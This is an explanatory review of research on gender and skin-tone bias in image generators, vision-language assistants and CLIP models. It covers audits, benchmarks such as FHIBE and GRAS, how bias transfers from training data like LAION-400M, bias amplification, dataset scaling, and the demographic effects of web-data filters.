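Classifier error can't explain gender gaps this large, but it could explain the smallest counts by race. The software classed 38 of the 1,600 people in GPT's images as Black, and none of those in Gemini's. Mislabelling 2.4% of white faces as Black would produce all 38.

Maurya and colleagues tested whether mentioning family income in a prompt changes the skin tone of the person in the generated image. They asked three image generators for an ID-style portrait of a person in each of 210 occupations "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". A second version of each prompt also specified a plain background, a neutral expression and no make-up. The generators produced 2,515 usable portraits.

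To choose a rater for the portraits, the researchers compared three models and 60 people on MST-E, a set of photographs of 19 people with known Monk tones, taken in varied lighting and poses. The raters saw the Monk scale beside each photograph and chose a number. The table gives the average error in Monk steps, the share of answers in the correct band (1–3, 4–6 or 7–10), and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

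| Rater | Average error | Correct band | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 81% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 79% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 71% | 0.57 |
| Best person | 1.20 | 72% | 0.60 |
| Average person | 1.46 | 59% | 0.34 |

The people were volunteers recruited through QR codes at a university in Munich, and trained raters might do better. MST-E is also public, so the models may have seen its pictures in training. Still, the low human scores are a warning about any audit that relies on one person's judgement of each image. GPT-5 mini rated the generated portraits, with these results:

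| Generator | Average tone, high income | Average tone, low income | Tones 1–5, high income | Tones 1–5, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Image mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 97.9% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 100% | 83.7% |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 91.4% | 65.0% |

An average error of almost one step matters little here if the errors are random, because each average covers about 420 portraits. The stricter prompts reduced the income gap somewhat in all three generators, but chance could explain the reduction. The stricter prompts also made skin tones slightly lighter overall.

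This is strong evidence of association bias in skin tone, with two reservations. GPT-5 mini was given the whole portrait, so shabby clothes or a poor setting might have led it to assign a darker number to the same skin. Every prompt also included an income, so we can't tell whether "high income" made people lighter, "low income" made them darker, or both.

The absolute skin tones are less reliable than the gap. People in Gemini's images had lighter skin than those in the OpenAI generator's images according to GPT-5 mini's ratings, but darker skin according to Balestri's colour measurements. The two audits used different prompts and OpenAI generators as well as different methods, so Monk averages from different audits shouldn't be ranked together.

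Wilson and colleagues studied a wider range of associations, using 93 stigmatised identities from a published list, including having HIV, being homeless and being Muslim. They generated 50 images of each with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, specifying daylight and a neutral background in the prompts to limit the effect of lighting. For comparison, they also used a prompt for just "a person".

The average skin lightness of people with these identities fell from 66.5 in version 1.5 to 57.5 in XL. The researchers describe this as a growing association between stigma and dark skin, but skin in the comparison images darkened almost as much, from 66.8 to 58.3, so most of the change was not specific to these identities.

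Images for some identities darkened far more than the comparison images. Average lightness fell from 62.2 to 48.9 for the seven racial and ethnic identities, and from 61.2 to 38.1 for "working class or poor". The last result comes from a single prompt, but it agrees with what Maurya and colleagues found in newer commercial generators.

XL also produced less variety in skin tone. Wilson and colleagues measured how far each picture's skin colour was from the average for its prompt, using a colour-difference score on which skin tones less than 5 apart look very similar or identical. The average difference fell from 8.2 in version 1.5 to 4.6 in XL for stigmatised identities, and from 8.0 to 4.8 for the comparison images. A representation target based on average tone would not reflect this change, since a set of people who all have the same medium skin tone can have the same average as a varied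 set.

### FHIBE, a benchmark built on consent

Testing image models for bias requires photographs of real people, and most suitable datasets were collected from the web without those people's permission. Seven well-known datasets have been withdrawn by their creators. According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), some developers choose not to check for bias because they have no acceptable data.

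The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), by Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI, contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people agreed to this use of their pictures and can withdraw them later without losing their pay, which was typically 12 times the local minimum wage. To produce the final set, Sony collected 28,703 images at about $10.75 each and spent around $450,000 more on quality checks, legal work and a data platform. At that price, a web-scale training set built with consent would be too expensive. FHIBE is for testing only, except that developers may use it to train methods that detect or reduce bias.

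Participants chose from six skin tones based on the Fitzpatrick scale. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that participants gave their natural skin tone separately from the tone apparent in the photograph. This helps researchers tell a person's complexion from the effect of lighting. The sample isn't representative of the world. People with lighter skin and older people are under-represented, about 45% of the images come from Africa and 4% from Europe, and participants had to pass an English test. Dividing the images by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone at once produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images, too few for firm conclusions about most of them.

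Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test CLIP with a choice of male, female and gender-neutral captions. CLIP chose a neutral caption with a probability of 0.69 for people who use "he/him" and 0.38 for people who use "she/her", as if men were the default. It often got the gender wrong for people with unconventional hairstyles, such as men with long hair. It also linked people of African or Asian ancestry with rural scenes.

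BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, got people's pronouns wrong about five times as often for "she/her" as for "he/him". When asked why someone was likeable, it sometimes answered "because she is a woman". Both models are several years old, so these results are better evidence of what the benchmark can detect than of how current assistants behave.

FHIBE's detailed labels can also help explain why a program is less accurate for one group. Programs that check whether two photographs show the same person did worse for people who use "she/her", and the researchers traced this to greater variety in hairstyles within that group. A developer could address this by training the program to recognize people despite changes in hairstyle, without collecting more pictures of women.

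Two benchmarks gave opposite results about skin tone. Programs that detect people were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE and for lighter skin on FACET, a dataset of web images. The researchers examined one of these programs and found that it was more accurate when more of the body was visible. Among FHIBE images with most of the body in view, they found no significant difference between skin tones. Differences in how people were posed or hidden probably explain the apparent skin-tone bias.

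### Objects and backgrounds in gender benchmarks

Gender benchmarks have a similar weakness, because men and women tend to appear in different settings in real photographs. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, tested four image sets used to measure gender bias. They trained classifiers to guess a person's gender from other parts of the picture, using equal numbers of men and women so that chance would give 50%. With only a list of the objects in the image, the classifiers were right 71–81% of the time. The background alone, with the person blacked out, gave 58–66%. Even a version shrunk to eight by eight pixels, which keeps little except colour, gave 56–68%.

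These features are proxies, which correlate with gender but are not gender itself. To see how much they affected bias scores, the researchers changed them slightly and tested the models again. The score for assistants was the gap between images of men and images of women in how often the model answered "yes" to questions such as "Is this person selfish?". Lightly blurring the background changed the gap for one assistant, LLaVA-OneVision, by 166% on one dataset. Hiding some objects in another dataset moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased. For CLIP models, which the researchers tested by searching for images, the largest change was 51%. Changes in lighting, which was only weakly correlated with gender in most of the datasets, usually had little effect.

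The largest percentage changes can be misleading when the initial gap is small. For example, a gap that grows from 1 percentage point to 2.7 has increased by 170%. The changes in ranking are more worrying because developers use rankings to choose a model.

Hirota and colleagues recommend that researchers publish each bias score with a measure of how much it varies when the background, objects and colours change. This is sensible, but their example of how to use the two numbers is less convincing. They would prefer a model with a bias score of 0.05 that varies by 10% to one with a score of 0.03 that varies by 50%. Even after a 50% increase, the second score would be 0.045, the same as the first after a 10% decrease.

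A gap caused by proxies can still harm people. If an assistant rates anyone pictured in a kitchen as less suited to management, and more of the people photographed in kitchens are women, women get lower ratings on average. But the lower ratings come from the kitchen setting, so removing information about gender from the model might not help.

### Questions that assistants won't answer

The wording of a question can change a bias score too. For the GRAS benchmark, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues asked five small open models whether people in 5,010 photographs had each of 100 personality traits, such as "honest" or "cruel" (*Ask Me Again Differently*, 2025). They worded each question in five ways, including "Is the person in the image honest?" and "Does the person look honest?", and recorded the probability of "yes". The answers differed significantly between wordings that should mean the same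 thing.

GRAS is one of the few benchmarks that test assistants by Monk tone, with equal numbers of images for all ten tones. Every model gave above-average "yes" probabilities for at least 80% of the negative traits for tones 8 and 9, but for no more than 12% for tones 4 to 6. Results didn't worsen steadily from light to dark, since the lightest tone was above average for at most 16% of the positive traits, fewer than most of the middle tones. Facial expressions may explain some of the differences, because the researchers had no labels for them and couldn't rule this out. Men were above average for 62–100% of the negative traits and women for 0–6%.

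The overall GRAS score is much less informative. It counts the traits for which a model's answers differ significantly between groups, averaged over gender, race, age and skin tone. All five models scored between 98 and 100. A tiny difference counts as much as a large one if there are enough images to detect it. A trait also counts if even one of the five wordings gives a significant result at the 5% level. If those five tests were independent, an unbiased model would score about 23, although Malik and colleagues treat zero as the ideal.

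Many newer assistants refuse to judge strangers in this way. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) took 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks and counted the refusals. GPT-5 refused 49–97% of them, depending on the benchmark, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81–100%. At a refusal rate of 97%, only nine of 300 answers are left to compare. Counting refusals as neutral answers would make the model appear almost free of bias, even though the test had hardly measured its bias.

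To avoid refusals, the researchers attached a photo of a face with the note "I've attached my photo" and gave the assistant a task unrelated to the person, such as writing a story about an imaginary character, explaining linear algebra or answering exam questions. No model refused. The researchers then scored how much the results differed between photos of different groups, from 0 (identical) to 100 (the greatest possible difference).

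Stories showed the largest gender differences. Stories for male users had more characters who were mechanics, and those for female users had more nurses. The scores ranged from 14.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 48.0 for one version of the open model InternVL3.5, with GPT-5 at 14.5. Exam accuracy hardly depended on the user's gender, with scores between 0.5 and 3.4. The study also covered race, and GPT-5 had the lowest story score for race at 16.8. It did not measure skin tone.

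Even an unbiased model would score slightly above zero for stories, because two sets of 500 stories never contain exactly the same mix of jobs. Differences between models are therefore more informative than the scores. It is also unclear where in the model the bias arises. The researchers allow an assistant to match the character's gender to the user's, but not to let the user's gender affect the character's job. An assistant might give a man a male hero and then make the hero a mechanic because the hero is male. In that case, the photograph only triggers a stereotype the model could have learned entirely from text.

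## How imbalances in training data become bias in a model

Researchers long assumed that skewed data produce skewed models, but they could rarely check because nobody had recorded who appears in the largest datasets. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides those records for a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images that developers have used to train CLIP models. The researchers then tested how well simple counts from the data predict a model's bias. The counts predicted gender bias fairly well, but the test was inconclusive for race and didn't cover skin tone.

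### Labelling 200 million people

LAION-400M is a list of links, and links stop working over time. Girrbach and colleagues used a copy downloaded in September 2022, with about 91% of the original pairs. They labelled it in five steps:

1. Detection software drew a box around each person it found, 277 million in all. A human checker judged 82.5% of a sample of 200 images entirely correct. In 10% the software had boxed something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone.
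2. The researchers dropped boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.
3. Three assistants that read images labelled a sample of three million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". The researchers kept 100,000 of these, nearly all unanimous, and used them to train and test a gender classifier.
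4. For race and ethnicity, they searched the captions for words linked with seven categories, such as the names of countries. The same three assistants labelled a million images per category, and the researchers built a second classifier from a sample of the unanimous answers.
5. The two classifiers then labelled every box.

The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of test images, but these came from the same mostly unanimous pool, so they were easier than average. On two outside datasets it scored 95% and 90%. Two people also labelled 648 of the images by hand. Compared with their labels, the classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes assigned a gender to a mostly hidden person based on their clothes when the human labellers chose "unclear". A few of the gender counts therefore rest on stereotypes about clothing.

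Race was much harder to classify. Agreement between the classifier and the human labellers had a kappa of 0.638, where 1 is perfect, and agreement between the two humans was 0.654, so the classifier matched a person's judgement almost as well as another person did. A better classifier could hardly improve on this, because the people often disagreed, for example about who looked white, Latino or Middle Eastern.

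Men made up about 42% of the boxes and women 35%, with the rest mixed or unclear, so 55% of the people with a clear gender label were men. Only 17% of the images showed both men and women, so most captions accompany one gender alone, which gives a model many chances to link words with gender. About 28% of the boxes were labelled white, roughly four times as many as Black, the next largest group. More than half had no clear race label.

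The researchers then looked at images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the whole dataset. Men's share was 57% higher, so if men were half of the people overall, they would be about 79% of those in the crime images. The share was 51% higher for Black people and 206% higher for Middle Eastern people, and 22% lower for both white and East Asian people. The race figures are based on perceived race, not skin tone.

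Not all of these captions accuse the person in the picture. The word list includes "terrorist" and "thug", but also "prosecution", "arrest" and "battery", so some of the people may be lawyers, police officers or victims, and "battery" may sometimes mean a phone battery. These differences affect CLIP less than they would a reader, because the model learns from the pairing of image and caption regardless of why they were paired.

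### Predicting gender bias from the counts

The transfer test covers 2,261 social roles and occupations, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and 356 general words. For each word, Girrbach and colleagues found the images whose captions contain it, kept those showing only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. This share measures the data's bias for that word.

A version of the embedding association test was used to measure CLIP's bias by comparing how close each word is to images of women and to images of men. For Stable Diffusion, the measure was the number of women in pictures generated from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", with a target of 100 usable pictures per word.

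They then fitted a straight line that predicts the model's bias from the data's bias. The quality of the fit is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the model's average)

For one CLIP model, R² was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on which photographs of men and women the researchers used. The highest figure came from LAION-400M's own images. Eleven other CLIP models followed the same pattern, and two versions of Stable Diffusion gave 0.64 and 0.63.

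The researchers summarise these results by saying that the data predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias. That percentage is a share of the variation between words, not of the bias itself. The table gives the percentage of women for four invented words in a dataset and in the output of four invented models.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | |
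| Model A | 20 | 10 | 70 | 60 | 0.62 |
| Model B | 5 | 35 | 65 | 95 | 1.00 |
| Model C | 47 | 49 | 51 | 53 | 1.00 |
| Model D | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 1.00 |

Model A is close to the published results. The best line predicts values of 13, 31, 49 and 67. The squared errors add up to 980 and the squared differences from the average to 2,600, so R² is 1 − 980/2,600, or 0.62. The data predict the other three models perfectly, with an R² of 1, although Model B exaggerates every skew in the data, Model C has almost no bias, and Model D produces 20 points fewer women for every word. A high R² therefore means that the data predict which words lean further towards men or women than others, but it does not measure how far the model leans.

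It also doesn't mean that balancing the data would remove 60–70% of the bias. The same social patterns shape most web datasets, so counts from one dataset will tend to match the bias of a model trained on another. For example, the Stable Diffusion versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, but the researchers used counts from the smaller LAION-400M because they expected the two to be similar. If one dataset can stand in for another, a good fit can't establish that particular images caused the bias.

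Changing the data and retraining the model gives better evidence, as in experiments that swap the pronouns in training text. The effects can be hard to predict. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, 2024) reports that removing near-duplicates from LAION-400M before training strengthened some biases and weakened others.

The race test failed because there was too little data. Black people appear in about 7% of the boxes, so among 100 people pictured for a word, about seven would be Black, and chance could easily make it four or ten. That variation can hide a real difference between occupations. The gender counts are uncertain too, but occupations differ so much in their share of women that the pattern is still visible. The result therefore gives no reason to think that racial bias transfers less than gender bias. The researchers suggest repeating the race test on rebalanced data.

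### What the counts leave unexplained

Part of the remaining 30–40% is probably measurement error. Changing only the test photographs moved the R² for the same CLIP model by 0.14, a shift the training data can't explain. The fit was also worse for the general words, many of them adjectives that often appear in captions about things other than people.

Indirect associations may account for more of the bias. Suppose "toolbox" often appears in captions with "mechanic", and most pictures of mechanics show men. A model could then link "toolbox" with men even if few of the toolbox pictures contain a person. The test counts only direct pairings of a word with men or women, so it would miss this link. Girrbach and colleagues name indirect associations as a likely cause but haven't measured them.

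They also suggest that the training procedure affects how strongly a model absorbs a skew, for example through the order in which it sees the data. Testing this would require training CLIP models from scratch. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained little more of the variation, raising R² by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Their last candidate explanation is bias amplification, in which a model is more skewed than its data. But amplification lowers R² only if it is uneven. Model B in the table amplifies every skew by the same factor, and its R² is still 1. Detecting amplification requires comparing a model's output directly with its data.

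### Bias amplification and mismatched captions

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made that comparison for gender in Stable Diffusion. For each occupation, let T be the percentage of women in the training images and G the percentage in the generated ones. Then:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

If 25% of the engineers in the training images are women but only 10% of the generated ones are, the shares are 25 and 40 points from an even split, so amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. A negative result means that the generated images are closer to an even split than the training data. The researchers leave out occupations that are mostly men in one set and mostly women in the other.

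Researchers generated 500 images for each of 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For comparison, they took 500 training images per occupation whose captions mentioned that occupation. Average amplification was 12.57 points, so the model appeared to have made the stereotypes in its data considerably worse.

However, about 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did. Captions stated gender more often when it was unexpected, as they did for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The fairer comparison is therefore with images whose captions also leave gender out, and women are rarer in those. For engineers, women made up 40% of the images whose captions stated a gender and 10% of the rest, the same share as in the model's output.

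Context also differed, since training captions with the word "president" included presidents of companies and sports organisations, while the prompt mostly produced heads of state. The researchers therefore also selected the captions whose wording was closest to the prompts. In a last test, they used the training captions as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
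| Captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions closest in wording to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Closest captions that don't state gender | 4.35 |
| All captions, used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Captions that don't state gender, used as prompts | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure understates the amplification because many of those prompts specified a gender, and the model drew that gender 98% of the time. The 2.05 figure is a better estimate of how much the model amplifies the imbalance when the prompt doesn't specify gender. Some amplification also remained for the ordinary prompts. With the closest matching captions, it was 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" and 1.11 for "A photo of the face of". Another possible source is the part of the model that processes the prompt, which came from OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP's training data are secret, so nobody can include them in the comparison.

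The mismatch accounts for about two-thirds of the apparent amplification, but users, who tend to type short prompts that don't specify gender, still get 10% women for "engineer". The mismatch also affects the remedy, because a developer could balance the dataset's gender counts by adding many pictures captioned "female mechanic" and still change little about the images generated for "mechanic".

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) tested whether OLMo 7B, a language model whose training text is public, amplifies the gender bias in that text. They sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. They then had OLMo and two further-trained versions of it continue or answer prompts such as "On a typical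 day, the [occupation] ...", and collected over three million responses.

The original model's output followed the proportions in the data closely, with slightly fewer women. The researchers call this amplification, but they measure it differently from Seshadri and colleagues, by subtracting the share of women in the data from the share in the output. If an occupation goes from 80% women to 70%, their measure shows a loss for women, while Seshadri and colleagues' image formula shows a move towards balance. The researchers also compared output from neutral prompts with training sentences of all kinds, so a mismatch like the one in the image captions could explain a small difference.

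### Whether larger datasets make bias worse

Developers have usually improved models by collecting more data. Birhane and colleagues measured how often CLIP models label portraits "criminal", comparing models trained on LAION-400M with models of the same design trained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion image-text pairs. The table gives the percentage of men labelled "criminal". ViT-L-14 is the largest model, with almost three times as many parameters as either of the other two.

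| Model | Black men, 400M | Black men, 2B | White men, 400M | White men, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 89.0 | 49.5 | 62.6 | 26.9 |
| ViT-B-32 | 99.5 | 79.6 | 89.3 | 33.3 |
| ViT-L-14 | 12.4 | 77.4 | 8.1 | 61.3 |

The label became much more common in the large model and less common in the two smaller ones. The researchers give a figure of 77% for Black faces in the large model, but that figure covers only men. The figure for Black women was 41%. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier study of the same two datasets, had already found that the average "criminal" score for Black men nearly tripled, from 0.22 to 0.65.

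The gap between Black and white men follows a different pattern. It grew from 4 points to 16 in the large model and shrank slightly in ViT-B-16, from 26 to 23. In ViT-B-32 it grew from 10 to 46, so by the definition of association bias that model got worse, even though it labelled men in both groups as criminals less often.

The large model's 63-point rise in "criminal" for Black men is also less dramatic than it looks, because "suspicious person", another of the eight labels, fell by 65 points. The model had mostly replaced one insulting label with another. The change was worse for white women, for whom "human being" fell by 56 points, with most of those points moving to "suspicious person".

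The datasets also differed in how they were filtered. LAION's curators kept an image only if a CLIP model scored its similarity to its caption at or above a set minimum, which was 0.30 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the larger collection. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that training settings probably also played a part, and that different labels could reverse the results. Because the three designs gave conflicting results, the comparison is good evidence that more data doesn't reliably reduce racial bias, but weak evidence that more data causes it.

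Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of dataset size better in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They trained CLIP-type models on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, and compared models trained with equal amounts of computing. The smaller sets were random samples of the largest, so the mix of people stayed the same.

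Gender bias hardly changed as the data grew. The models scored "male" above "female" for 83–88% of random pictures from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, with no consistent trend. This percentage ignores how much higher "male" scored, so even a slight lean could produce it. Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs also didn't reduce the models' tendency to link men and women with different jobs, such as "manager" and "secretary".

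The researchers report smaller differences in accuracy between households with different incomes and between regions of the world. The income gap narrowed clearly in only one of three model sizes. The study didn't test race or skin tone, so it can't show whether the "criminal" result was due to size.

More data may still help with some errors. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models on whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Blond men are rare in the test set, and a model that uses gender as a clue to hair colour will get them wrong. Models with more training data tended to do better on their worst group (a rank correlation of 0.57). Larger models did too, but in 16 of 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger one did worse. The study had no comparison that isolated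 the amount of data equally well, and the bigger datasets often came from different sources.

More training data can also give a model subtler biases. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that among 43 CLIP models, only those trained on the largest dataset linked faces to traits such as trustworthiness as people do. This bias concerns facial appearance and doesn't directly involve gender or skin tone.

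These findings are compatible because a model can get better at recognising unusual cases while also learning more of the associations in its data. A larger sample of the same web pages contains the same associations. The content of the data seems to matter more than the amount. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) reached that conclusion in *Data Matters Most* by comparing OpenAI's original CLIP with models trained on LAION data, and Ghate and colleagues found that the choice of dataset was the strongest predictor of bias across their 131 CLIP models.

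### From pretraining to later tasks

Developers usually train a pretrained model further before they release it, either for a single task, such as detecting hate speech, or to follow instructions. If the pretrained model's bias carried over, removing it before this further training would protect every system built on the model. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed et al., 2022) tested this "bias transfer hypothesis" in language models and concluded that removing bias from the pretrained model is not enough. Developers would still have to deal with bias in the later training and its data.

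Reducing bias early can still help. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), researchers first trained a language model on one or more tasks with a method that reduces bias. They then replaced its final layer, which makes the decisions, and trained it on a new task without trying to reduce bias further. The tasks included predicting people's occupations from short biographies and working out whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers report that the benefit carried over to the new tasks. This fits with Steed's title, since a method can be useful without being sufficient. It also fits with the weak link that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found between bias scores for embeddings and bias in finished systems, because later training can add new bias or hide existing bias.

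Thaler and colleagues ran a newer test, closer to how chat models are made, using OLMo. They compared the original model with one further trained on example instructions and answers, and with another also trained on preferences between answers. Both further-trained models wrote about women more often than the original, so representation bias fell, but they still associated women and men with stereotypical occupations. Some of the improvement may come from the change of format, because the original model completed unfinished sentences while the other two answered questions.

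Systems that contain a CLIP model can inherit its bias without any further training. Girrbach and colleagues report that Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested two such systems. One, which answered questions about photographs, identified 97% of white people as American but only 3% of Asian people. The other, which altered portraits to match a prompt, lightened the skin of people from every racial group in the study when the prompt was "an American person".

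## What filtering web data does to the people in it

Developers usually filter the data they collect from the web before training a model on it, removing material such as pornography, abuse and captions that don't match their pictures. The usual filters can remove one group more often than another, even though they don't use gender or skin tone as a criterion. Most of the evidence concerns gender, and some concerns race or region of origin rather than skin tone.

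### How the filters work

The simplest filter uses a blocklist, a fixed list of words, and removes any sentence or page that contains one of them, whatever the context. The filter for C4, a well-known collection of web text, used a list of mostly sexual words.

A toxicity classifier is a model trained on texts that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. It estimates the probability that a new text is toxic, and the developer removes texts that score above a chosen threshold. It can use context to some extent, but it can also learn its labellers' prejudices.

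A quality classifier compares web pages with writing that the developer trusts. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one on Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended, and discarded web pages that differed too much from them.

For images, the usual filter is a CLIP score, which measures the similarity between the embeddings of a picture and its caption. LAION's curators kept pairs above a fixed minimum score, while the makers of DataComp, a benchmark for comparing filters, kept the top 30% of pairs. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) explains that each team in DataComp selects data from the same pool, trains a CLIP model on its selection and tests it on 38 classification and retrieval tasks. A filter does well if the resulting model is accurate on those tasks, regardless of which people are missing from the data.

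### How a filter can change the share of women

Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs of men and 500 of women, and 20 of the men and 100 of the women are wearing revealing clothes. A filter for sexual images removes 90% of the revealing photographs and, by mistake, 5% of the others. It removes 42 photographs of men (18 revealing and 24 others) and 110 of women (90 revealing and 20 others). That leaves 458 men and 390 women, so the share of women falls from 50% to 46%, although the filter applied the same rule to everyone.

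In general:

women per man after filtering = women per man before × (share of women kept ÷ share of men kept)

In the example, this is 1 × (0.78 ÷ 0.916), or 0.85 women per man. The formula also shows why removal rates can mislead. A filter that removes 2% of women and 1% of men removes women at twice the rate of men, but it lowers the ratio by only 1%. A filter that keeps 20% of women and 30% of men lowers it by a third. A given percentage-point gap between groups therefore changes the ratio most when a filter discards most of the data, as CLIP-score filters usually do.

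### What text filters remove

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compared seven text filters on five samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each sample contained about 103,000 English documents. Software found people's names and matched them to entries in Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. This gave about 128,000 mentions of people per sample, of which 21.5% were of women. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. The "postcolonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

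| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase blocklist | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText (toxicity) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality, based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
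| Quality, based on Reddit links | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The five harm filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men of the same origin in nine of ten comparisons, and the tenth was a tie. Profanity-check removed mentions of Western women about four times as often as those of Western men, but the gap for Perspective was about four mentions out of 22,000.

Filtering had little effect on the overall gender balance. Even the Shutterstock list, which had the widest gap in percentage points, would lower women's share of mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2%. The list's most common matches included "sex", "porn" and "nude", but also "dick", which is also a man's first name, so the list may have removed some men only because of their name. If so, the gap for sexual content is wider than the table shows.

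Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actors more than any other occupation. Women who worked as models were among the most affected postcolonial women. The men they removed had much the same occupations as men in the full sample. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing such text isn't necessarily bad. It leaves fewer women in the data, but it may also weaken the association a model learns between women and sex.

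The quality filters had the opposite effect on gender. The one based on Reddit links removed so many more mentions of men that women's share of mentions would rise to 24.7%. However, it could not replace a harm filter, because it kept 69% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, compared with 55% of all sentences.

The study covers only named people with a Wikidata entry, most of whom are Western men, so it can't show what happens to text about "my sister" or "a nurse". In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues also counted general words for gender. The Shutterstock list flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. These figures are high because the researchers counted only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The other three filters flagged sentences about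 women and men at rates within two percentage points of each other. The Shutterstock list also flagged 76.8% of sentences about transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those about cisgender people.

Two linguistics students then reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. One of these was about a Black woman who sang about sexual pleasure in the early 1970s. The researchers had chosen many of the 500 sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the percentage for flagged text in general could be quite different. Still, the result suggests that better filters could keep more text about women without keeping more abuse.

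### What CLIP scores remove

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied DataComp's CLIP filter to 12.8 million image-caption pairs and kept the top 30%. They ran Amazon's face-analysis software on a sample of 100,000 images and used the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Before filtering, the sample had 42.1% more images of men than of women. Afterwards it had 63.9% more, so women's share fell from 41% to 38%. A second method of estimating perceived gender gave a smaller drop, from 44% to 42%.

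Among people who appeared to be under 20, the filter kept female faces more often than male ones, but it kept older women much less often than older men. Hong and colleagues' results for race don't fit well with the general pattern they describe, in which groups that are already rare lose the most. White faces were by far the most common, but they passed less often than faces labelled Latino or Black. Only faces labelled Asian had a lower pass rate.

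The filter may also strengthen stereotypes. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often if they also mentioned men, and captions containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often if they also mentioned women. This may be because a CLIP model that already links technology with men gives higher scores to image-caption pairs that fit the link. But the captions may also have differed in how well they described the images, and Hong and colleagues don't claim to have separated the two causes.

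Wang and colleagues trained models of the same design on three sets of five billion English image-caption pairs. They chose one set with a CLIP filter, one with their own classifier and one at random. The CLIP filter gave the best results on standard, mostly Western tests, but both filters led to worse results than random selection on other tasks, particularly those involving cultural diversity. Because the three sets were the same size, the worse results came from which pairs the filters kept. The researchers report that filtering can also harm fairness, but they didn't test skin tone.

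Some newer methods have a model select the data for its own further training. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) warns that this tends to favour examples that confirm what the model has already learned. The paper's method mixes in other data to counteract this. The paper also suggests filtering some groups' data less strictly than others', which would require developers to identify those groups first.

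### The comparison of 131 CLIP models

Ghate and colleagues considered how datasets had been filtered in their study of bias in 131 CLIP models, which had 26 training datasets and 55 architectures between them. They ran 26 embedding association tests on each model and used a regression to predict the effect size, d, from the model's architecture, number of parameters, and the source and size of its training data. The choice of dataset predicted bias best, while architecture, model size and the amount of data made no significant difference.

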